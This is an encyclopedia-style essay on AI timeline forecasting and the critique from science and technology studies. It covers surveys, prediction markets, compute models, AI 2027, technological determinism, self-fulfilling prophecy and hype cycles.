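# Determinism, hype and self-fulfilling prediction in AI forecasting: the critique from science and technology studies

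## AI forecasts and the sociology of prediction

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular capabilities, and what will follow. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ and the choice of definition can change a forecast date by decades. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean an estimate of when a given capability will arrive. Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories consider timelines when they plan.

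Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another, ask who issues AI forecasts, who benefits from them, and what people do because they believe them. Many hold that these forecasts help produce the future they describe.

### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to ask the people who build it. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Some respondents name the year by which a milestone will have, say, a 50% chance of being feasible, while others estimate the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. Each respondent supplies three pairs of year and probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves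 into one, and that both steps require judgement. The median reported in newspapers therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices.

The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers answered the fourth round in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey, reports that they gave HLMI an even chance by 2042. The figure had been 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. When asked when it would be possible to build machines that do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same situation, since an occupation is a set of tasks, and the survey team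 is not sure why the answers are 56 years apart. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and included 1,580 respondents in the analysis. Staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by a standing panel of AI specialists and superforecasters (generalists with strong records on earlier questions). The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of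 the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave even odds that AGI will arrive by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Even odds within an 80% chance imply that the median expert's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

Crowd forecasts and prediction markets pool the guesses of anyone who takes part. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users enter predictions that are scored once the answer is known. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, puts the Metaculus median for AGI at about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in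 2020. Platforms can settle only questions with checkable answers, so their staff write narrow criteria, which are easier to meet than AGI in the full sense. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes crowd dates earlier. They add that money bet on a distant question is locked up until the question is settled, and that when few people trade, those with a stake in AI companies can push the price.

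Metaculus has a good record on well-specified questions that resolve soon, and AI systems have begun to match it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, though a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Nobody can yet check whether the skill of people or AI systems on short-term questions carries over to unprecedented events.

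Other forecasters build models around compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. They estimate how much compute a capability would need, project how fast the supply will grow, and find the year when supply would meet that need. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), the most influential example, based the requirement largely on estimates of the human brain's computing capacity and reached a median forecast of about 2050.

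The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, runs a current model of this type. It measures computing power as "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Its central milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group first set the requirement for this milestone using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a coding task a model can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it is unclear what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They subtract one from this factor, estimate how long the result takes to double, and project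 the doubling forward. An uplift of 1.5, for example, gives 0.5, and three successive doublings raise the uplift to 2, 3 and then 5.

The model also assumes that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, so its forecast dates shift sharply at any sign that this has begun. In the autumn of 2026, for example, METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) then forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted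 the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

A narrative scenario follows one path in detail, with actors, decisions and consequences. On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, an account of how humanity might avoid catastrophe from AI. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the group calls it a strategic scenario, not a prediction. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the group's earlier work, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they began writing scenarios because they saw no good ones that played events all the way through. Such stories need dates, and readers easily take those dates for the writers' best estimate. AI 2027, the group's month-by-month story of a race to superhuman AI, kept 2027 even though the lead author's median had already moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's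 *Introducing AI 2027* explains that he still considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that changing it would have been annoying.

### Why the dates differ

The central forecast dates in circulation in 2026 include 2027, 2033, 2042 and 2050. Different definitions explain some of the spread, since an AI that can replace a laboratory's researchers might exist for years before one that beats strong professionals in every office occupation. But they don't explain all of it. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, including physical ones, and so appears harder to achieve than AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, yet the researchers asked about HLMI gave a date eight years earlier. The institute also requires commercial release and panel agreement, which may add some delay. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answered and how the question was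 worded.

Each date is also conditional. The researchers in the survey assume that science continues without disruption, the panel's date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the AI Futures Project leaves out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. Readers who repeat the dates usually omit these conditions, and whether to slow down is a political choice.

Recent evidence has cast doubt on forecasts at both ends of the range. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo,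 Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that they inferred from METR's November report. That report is weak evidence, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

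### What STS scholars mean by prediction

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Science and technology studies (STS) developed largely in opposition to this view. From the 1980s, STS researchers collected cases in which users, firms, states and engineers steered a technology in one direction when others were possible, and they came to distrust any account of a technology that leaves out the people who shaped it.

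The interest in prediction within science and technology studies has an older source in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a 1948 essay by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Its best-known illustration is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. Like any bank, it has lent out or invested most of their money, so it cannot repay them all at once. Enough customers believe the rumour and try to withdraw their money that the bank fails. The person who started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that he was right all along. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which makes the belief true. He also applied the idea to racial discrimination. White trade unionists, he wrote, kept Black workers out of unions on the ground that they broke strikes, and exclusion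 left many of those workers with few ways to find a job other than strikebreaking. He also noted the reverse case, the self-defeating forecast, which fails because people act on it.

Half a century later the French sociologist Michel Callon made a related argument about economics. In *The Laws of the Markets* (1998) he argued that economists help shape and format the markets they study. This is an example of performativity, the capacity of a statement, model or forecast to change the thing it describes. The term goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that saying "I promise" is doing something, not describing it. Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), which distinguishes several types of performativity, supplied the best-known case. Traders in Chicago in the 1970s carried sheets of option prices calculated from a new formula, and as they traded on the sheets,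 market prices moved closer to the formula. Merton's rumour has to start out false and works because people believe it. A pricing formula can be roughly right from the start, and it can also work through sheets, software and exchange rules, whether or not anyone believes in it.

Work on technology itself dates from the 1990s, when the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip studied how a promise, once enough people accept it, becomes a requirement that engineers must meet. The sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about future technology shape action in the present, grew out of such work. Its standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Chip makers planned investment around this curve and so kept to it. Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling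 prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it left the curve. Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an STS collection on predictions, stress van Lente and Rip's qualification that the prophecy came true because people took it up and acted on it. A determinist reading leaves out those people and treats the improvement as automatic.

Hype is a narrower term than expectation. It refers to promises about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention, money or political support. Expectations can be sober, and Hogan and colleagues point out that one strand of STS treats predictions as a necessary, constructive part of developing anything new.

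### Wrong, interested, effective

Critics of AI forecasts often claim at once that a forecast is wrong, that it serves somebody's interests, and that it changes what happens. Variations on Merton's example of a bank run show that each claim can be true without the other two. Suppose a customer misreads the balance sheet, decides that the bank will fail, and tells nobody. His forecast is wrong, but it benefits no one and has no effect. Now suppose a rival banker publishes a correct analysis showing that the bank will fail, after regulators have already decided to close it. The analysis brings him customers but makes no difference to the bank. In Merton's own story, the depositors who pass on the rumour gain nothing and many lose their savings, but their forecast comes true because they repeated it.

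The claims also need different evidence. To show that a forecast is wrong, a critic needs the outcome, or at least a flaw in the reasoning. To show that it serves interests, she needs to know who funded it and who gained. To show that it changed events, she has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which is the hardest of the three. Press accounts of AI 2027 mix these claims. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* sets the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's verdict that the scenario is a work of fiction, which concerns accuracy, beside an interview in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it, which at most suggests influence. Evidence about interests is also hard to interpret. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, was prepared to lose about two million dollars in shares when he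 left OpenAI in 2024 so that he would remain free to criticise the company. Talk of imminent superhuman AI may still help such companies raise money, whatever the speaker's motives.

### Where the two sides part

Most forecasters concede that their dates are uncertain and that people react to them. They argue that officials and companies must make decisions anyway, that a numerical forecast makes assumptions easier to see than a vague phrase does, and that some inputs are informative. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and capital investment as robust evidence and any specific year as weak evidence. They also consider the feedback from forecast to action sometimes useful, because it lets firms and governments coordinate. Critics such as Hogan and colleagues reply that predictions can work as tools of power, strengthening views that already dominate and silencing others, and that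 the current hype about AI has secured a new round of investment. Others prefer anticipatory governance, which means preparing institutions for several possible futures without first predicting which will occur. Sarma and colleagues partly agree, comparing AGI planning with defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency without waiting for agreement on its probability.

Forecasters and their critics disagree about whether the regularities behind the forecasts, above all the steady gains from more compute, resemble laws of nature or depend on continued investment. If they depend on investment, it matters whether a forecast treats investment and policy as fixed facts or as choices that people could make differently. The two sides also disagree about whether AI forecasts have measurably influenced investment and governments, or have mostly accompanied decisions that people would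 have made anyway. Another dispute is whether a probability for an unprecedented event informs a decision or gives it false precision. Critics also make predictions that can be checked, since calling a promise hype means predicting that the technology will fall short of it.

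## The charge that AI forecasts present one future as inevitable

Critics who call an AI forecast determinist can mean several things, some much stronger than others. A forecaster may honestly reject the strong versions of technological determinism and still rely on a weak one.

### Kinds of determinism

Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, who edited the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), distinguished hard determinism from soft. Hard determinists hold that technology itself drives social change and that its consequences are inevitable. Soft determinists also think technology shapes history, but they trace the technology back to the economic, political and cultural conditions that produced it.

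In the same collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of technological determinism. Nomological determinism is the claim that the laws of nature, together with existing technology, allow only one course of development, whatever people want. Normative determinism describes a society that judges its decisions only by efficiency and productivity, so that moral and political objections stop counting. The third sense is unintended consequences, the unplanned and uncontrolled effects of inventions. Bimber thought that only nomological determinism deserved the name, because in a society that cares only about efficiency the cause is people's attitudes, and unplanned effects follow from laws and wars as well as from machines.

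In 2008, the STS scholar Sally Wyatt distinguished four kinds of technological determinism, largely by what people do with them. A manager who says that new software leaves no choice but to cut staff is using justificatory determinism. Descriptive determinism is an account of events in which technology develops apart from social influence and changes society. Methodological determinism is a research approach that starts with the technology and moves outwards to its effects. Wyatt's normative determinism, which is close to Bimber's, concerns technologies that have grown so large and complex that citizens can no longer hold anyone to account for them.

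An AI timeline does not by itself commit its author to any of these views. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. She may believe that the date is already fixed and that she lacks the information to work it out, like someone betting on a coin that has already landed under a cup. Or she may believe that the date depends on what governments decide, and that they could go either way. Even a very high probability is compatible with choice. People can be nearly certain that a neighbour will go to work on Monday and still think the neighbour could stay at home.

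A more telling test of determinism is what the forecaster expects to happen if people act differently. The AI Futures Project makes its date conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down, which implies that a slowdown could change the date. That is hard to reconcile with nomological determinism. The group's practice is closer to what Wyatt calls methodological determinism, since it projects the technology, holds most of politics fixed and examines what follows. A company that leaves out the condition and cites the date as proof that it has no choice but to race is using a working assumption to justify its own conduct.

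### How choices drop out of a forecast

Critics argue that forecasters present one path as the default, meaning what will happen unless somebody intervenes. In this account, forecasters then treat the decisions that keep the path going, such as funding a data centre or declining to pass a law, as trends, and treat a decision to stop as outside interference. The critics say that readers who accept this picture ask how to adapt rather than whether to go ahead.

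The last step, that belief in inevitability can make itself true, is the oldest part of the argument. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warned that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology will give up if they think they are fighting the inevitable. It concluded that a trend everyone considers inescapable probably will be. Its example was the household refrigerator, which it said runs on an electric motor rather than gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago. AI executives sometimes describe technology as inevitable too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible." Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, quotes the remark while arguing that AGI is not inevitable.

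Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, applied this criticism to AI 2027 in a social media post shortly after the scenario appeared in April 2025. She then discussed it with Jessica Dai in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast from the online magazine Reboot. Huang called the search for accurate predictions of AI outcomes "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought AI 2027 stressed its authors' credentials and wrapped their research in a very specific narrative, giving readers new to the subject the illusion that the near-term events were practically inevitable. She asked why the authors did not point out where people could change those events if they did not want them to happen.

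Huang's more specific complaints concern the form of the story. It runs so smoothly that a sceptical reader cannot easily match an event to the research behind it. The authors admit that their error bars are wide but present one trajectory, and readers anchor on it. Firms in the story replace workers with AI almost as soon as the capability exists, although real managers would have to make each of those decisions. International coordination plays little part. The two endings, human extinction and a flourishing future in space, depend on how a small oversight committee votes. Huang found this a bleak picture of human agency because one or two people decide everything. She thinks forecasting is useful for narrow, well-defined events such as elections, and she would have welcomed a version of the scenario that let readers explore several branches and see where different actions led.

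*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) anticipated part of this criticism. It described its story as one of many possible futures and "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, the writers acknowledged that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They denied doing so and added that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". But Huang's main criticism is not about intent. She had seen the disclaimer and complained that it was buried. A prediction can also help cause an outcome that nobody intends, as in Merton's example of a bank run, where the depositors did not want the bank to fail.

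Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, replied to Huang online, and she summarised what he said in her conversation with Dai. He did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and he doubted that the scenario would influence events that much. He said that policy recommendations would come later, and would make more sense to people who first understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to trying to get a few powerful people to use their influence privately, because there are "no adults in the room". Huang thought that he underrated his influence and could have held the scenario back until the recommendations were ready. They appeared as *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, about fifteen months after the scenario.

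Kokotajlo gave a fuller defence to the writer Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He said he was seriously worried that AI companies would use AI 2027 in their pitches to investors and as an excuse to cut corners on safety. But he thought they were rationalising what they already wanted to do, and would find another justification without his scenario. He also expected that thinking more about the dangers would improve people's chances of avoiding them. He compared keeping quiet to seeing a bus head for a cliff and not warning the driver in case the driver accelerated.

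Kokotajlo's two defences are consistent only if the scenario affects the public much more than it affects companies. That is possible, since AI executives already know the arguments and have strong motives, while most of the public has heard little. But Kokotajlo offered no evidence for it, and Huang's evidence for the opposite effect is also thin. She mentioned a friend in AI safety who found the scenario depressing and discouraging. MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, reacted differently. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario and still recommends investing in geopolitical stability and climate policy, in case humanity does pause AI.

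Huang's criticism of how AI 2027 presented its path and handled politics is stronger. The authors described the story in ways that readers could easily confuse. They called it their best guess in the introduction, and in November 2025 they added a reminder that their median dates had been later than 2027. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies that events would probably move more slowly. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of the exact story coming true was extremely small. Even if each of ten events has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8^10).

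Kokotajlo told Sun that an early draft had SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, becoming law. The bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation, which he described as "us reading the tea leaves on the trends". The authors evidently knew that the bill could have gone either way, but readers cannot tell from the published version that the authors once expected a different outcome.

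Kokotajlo's remedy is to have many more scenarios, so that readers can compare them and not mistake one for the future. The group held a contest to encourage this, but he considered most of the roughly 15 entries poor. Eli Lifland, another co-author, told AXRP that a concrete story gives others something to build on, since they can say which events they think would or would not happen. Such a story also makes the subject feel more pressing than an abstract argument does. That vividness helps the authors warn people, but it also makes a single scenario easier to mistake for the future.

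### Interests and resistance

Andy Stirling and Adrian Smith study science and technology policy at the University of Sussex. According to the university's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), they argue that the future depends on who holds power over choices about technology, and that determinism persists because the appearance of a fixed future suits those who hold that power. They want researchers to expose these interests and explore technological paths that reflect other economic and political values. They also call for a wider range of social and ecological possibilities, more humility and precaution when outcomes are uncertain, and more public participation in decisions about technology.

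Convenience cannot be the whole explanation. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds the same way of speaking in the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders, who has no interest in protecting technology billionaires. In a video lecture in October 2025, he treated AI as a force that acts on society and proposed a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. These measures would change who gains and loses from AI, but would do much less to change which systems companies build, the choice Stirling and Smith most want to open up.

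Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises determinist forecasts of AI risk, mainly scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. He objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that would check it, such as strikes, protest movements, new laws and open conflict. He also objects that they assume much the same rollout everywhere, although institutions in the United States, China and the European Union differ greatly. He thinks AI 2027 may be closer to reality in depicting rivalry between states.

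Jedlička concedes that determinism is useful for directing attention to physical and energy limits that will almost certainly apply. His historical examples support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. They show that people resisted a technology or shaped its form, but not that they stopped it. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but mechanisation continued. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a long dispute over the width of British railway tracks, but railways would have spread with either width.

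### The case that the path is fixed

Some people in AI defend determinism openly. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physics and economic incentives largely settle in advance the order in which people discover technologies. They compare humanity to a stream that flows into a valley by the easiest route.

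Much of their evidence comes from independent invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose ancestors had lived apart for some ten thousand years, both had intensive farming, monumental buildings and states with bureaucracies. The authors conclude that the economy will be fully automated, and that people can hasten this but not prevent it. Their company stands to gain from that outcome, which is a good reason to examine the argument carefully but does not refute it.

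Simultaneous inventions show that one inventor rarely matters much once the ingredients are available, but not that the ingredients had to become available. Hall and Héroult, for example, drew on the same published chemistry and used electricity that new generators had made cheap. The Aztec comparison holds only at a very coarse level, since the Aztecs smelted no iron, built no ocean-going fleets and put wheels on small figurines but not on carts. Even if inventions had to come in a fixed order, their dates could vary, and most disputes about AI timelines concern a few years or decades. If people can hasten automation by working on it, they can also delay it by not working on it, and the delay may give them enough time to make a dangerous technology safer.

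Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, gave a more careful version of the determinist argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He proposed that military and economic competition selects technologies, and called this military–economic adaptationism. Suppose one of several rival states builds railways and can move troops and goods much faster than its neighbours. Some neighbours copy it, and others lose territory or trade. After a few generations nearly every surviving state has railways, including states whose people disliked them. This can happen even if nobody believes railways are inevitable, so changing how people talk about technology would not prevent it.

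Dafoe also limited the claim, arguing that selection shows up across many societies and long periods. Choices matter most over short periods and in the details of a design, where STS scholars have done much of their work. Both sides can therefore be right about different scales. A forecast for the next few years, in which a handful of companies and two governments are the main actors, is closer to the scale at which particular decisions matter.

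Competition can also begin with a belief about a rival. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs were possible and pointed to German activity. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, grew out of the response to the letter. Technology and Society notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, and treats the letter as a model of how a warning can start the race it warns about. Since Germany was hardly competing, the pressure on the American programme came largely from a forecast.

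### Technologies that people held back

If Dafoe is right, people should be able to restrain a technology where competition is weak, the advantage it gives is small, or rivals can check on one another. Historical cases mostly fit this pattern.

Japan is the best-known example of a country turning away from a technology, through Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ended a long period of civil war, then restricted manufacture, and production fell. Later historians have objected that the government kept stocks of guns and that farmers used them against animals, so Japan controlled firearms more than it abandoned them. The restraint lasted while the shoguns faced no serious military rival, and Japan rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853. The example offers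 little comfort on AI, because the leading companies and countries already see one another as rivals.

Biological weapons are a mixed case. The United States renounced them in 1969, giving up little because they were unreliable and it had nuclear weapons. A treaty banning them came into force in 1975, but it had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Governments expect far more from AI than they did from germ warfare, so an AI ban without inspection would probably fare worse. Inspection might be easier, though, since the largest AI training runs need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory.

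Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries soon prohibited human reproductive cloning. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Cloning a person offers little profit and no military advantage, the risks to the child are severe, and would-be parents have other options. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most of his profession condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In both cloning and embryo editing, a small profession and its regulators could enforce a norm. AI also has a small group of specialists, but a company that stops developing the most advanced systems gives up enormous expected profits.

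In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause held until a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. Few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on the same public funders. AI companies also paused some training runs in 2026, but they rely on private investors who want results. Short pauses like these show that researchers can gain time to prepare, but not that they can give up a technology.

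Nuclear power shows that a rich country can reject a useful technology. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023 after decades of public opposition. It could do so because it had other sources of electricity and its neighbours' reactors did not threaten it. China kept building reactors. A country could reject advanced AI in the same way, at some loss to itself, but its decision would not stop development elsewhere.

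Nuclear weapons are the closest parallel to advanced AI, because they offer a large military advantage and rivalry over them is intense. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it. American promises of protection reduced some countries' need for a bomb. Nuclear material is hard to make and inspectors can track it, so controls on it have also limited the spread, though they began only after the first country had built a bomb. Advanced AI chips could play a similar role, since few firms can make them. But a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, while each new bomb needs more material.

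## The charge that AI forecasts work as hype

Military and economic rivalry can keep a technology going even when nobody likes it. Sociologists of expectations study a milder pressure, which begins when enough people agree that a technology is promising and can build up before anyone has a working device to compete over.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, traced how people turn promises into requirements. First, somebody promises that a technology will do something valuable, usually without saying exactly what or when. If research funders and companies accept the promise and write it into their programmes and plans, it becomes a requirement, because an engineer who ignores it has to explain why and a company that ignores it seems to be falling behind. To meet it, funders set money aside, and researchers get a period in which nobody expects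 a profit or a finished product. Their results, or the mere existence of a funded field, give them grounds for new and more specific promises, and the cycle repeats. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, note that repeated cycles may narrow the gap between the promises and the actual work, but do not always do so.

Van Lente and Arie Rip saw this happen in membrane technology, the filtering of liquids and gases through very fine barriers. Researchers and managers wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far companies in California had got. They took one another's efforts as proof that the field was real. One interviewee counted van Lente's research as proof too, reasoning that membranes must matter if somebody from a university was writing their history.

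As with the option-pricing formula, the people in this cycle do not have to believe the promise. A manager who doubts that membranes will work may fund them anyway because a rival has.

### Coordination among strangers

In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) stressed that expectations link groups that otherwise have little contact, such as scientists, officials and investors. *Reconsidering path creation in economic geography* draws on their article to make the point that expectations shape an organisation's strategy, and that the strategy in turn changes what others expect.

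Part of the explanation, according to Borup and Konrad, is that a vision of the future usually contains a script, which describes the roles that users, developers and officials will play. Suppose an electricity company hears that AI will need far more power, a student hears that it will need engineers, and a minister hears that other countries are investing. The company plans a new line, the student changes course and the minister funds a computing centre. Each can then cite what the others are doing as a reason to continue, even though they have never met.

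Joly and Le Renard (2021), who studied promises about genetics and nuclear energy, add that such promises make a new technology appear necessary, or at least highly desirable. Brown and Michael (2003) write in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and investors must keep funding it anyway.

None of this is deception. Shared expectations can be useful, as Moore's law was to chip makers. A promise becomes hype only when it goes beyond the evidence.

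### The cycle in AI

OpenAI's history fits van Lente's cycle fairly well. In 2018 the company said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, a promise with no date and little detail. In 2020 its researchers published scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and training computation. The curves suggested that larger models would perform better, which turned the promise into a specific requirement for more computing power and the money to buy it. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, partly to fund infrastructure for AGI. Two years later Sam Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI and that AI agents would soon join the workforce. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. By then the requirement had spread to governments. President Trump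 endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project whose backers argued that the United States had to stay competitive in AI.

The order of events does not show that the promise led Microsoft to invest. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and attracted a huge number of users within weeks, so Microsoft was also investing in a successful product. An investor who thought AGI was nonsense could still have wanted a share of that product. Finding out how much forecasts, rather than products, have influenced investment requires measurement.

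AI has been hyped before. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, recalls that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 in a proposal that also asked for research funds. By 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was complaining of daily reports that computers would soon take over people's jobs, although researchers had produced few usable breakthroughs. Borup and Konrad call this pattern a hype–disappointment cycle, in which expectations grow, suddenly lose their power to drive and coordinate people, and may later return with almost the same content.

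### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of this rise and fall is the hype cycle chart, which the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. It plots expectations against time. Gartner describes a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", when there is more hype than proof, and then a "Trough of Disillusionment", when early adopters report poor performance and low returns. Expectations recover as organisations learn to use the technology, and the curve ends on a plateau, where the technology is mainstream.

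The chart is a poor model of what van Lente described because it places a technology on a curve without showing who accepted the promise, what they then had to do or why funders kept paying. It also uses a single curve, although scientists, officials and investors can become excited, and disappointed, at different times.

The curve does not describe most technologies well either. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of the charts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The Economist extended his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many became common without following that sequence. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. Gartner concedes that some innovations drop out along the way.

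Some technologies do not fit Gartner's hype curve. IEEE Spectrum notes that wireless communication reached the peak in 2000 and then disappeared from the chart because most homes and businesses already had it. Electric cars seemed promising a century ago, faded, and came back.

Generative AI shows how hard it is to test a placement on the chart. In August 2024, during a sharp fall in the stock market, Fortune (2024) reported that Gartner had moved generative AI past the peak and towards the trough. OpenAI's record funding round followed eight months later. Gartner could answer that its axis measures expectations, not investment, and that many companies were disappointed with their AI projects. But the chart has no unit for expectations, so nobody can show that the placement was wrong. Gartner's clients also use the charts to decide when to buy, so placing a technology in the trough may lose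 it customers.

### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI is surrounded by "deep hype", which can last without the usual rise and fall. Ordinary hype, in his account, is short-lived and concerns a particular product or breakthrough, which investors rush to fund because they fear the opportunity will soon close. Deep hype, he argues, rests on promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check them now and believers may never be disappointed. Promoters can keep saying that AGI is close enough to justify investment and far enough away to excuse the lack of results. He also counts nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain–computer interfaces as cases of deep hype.

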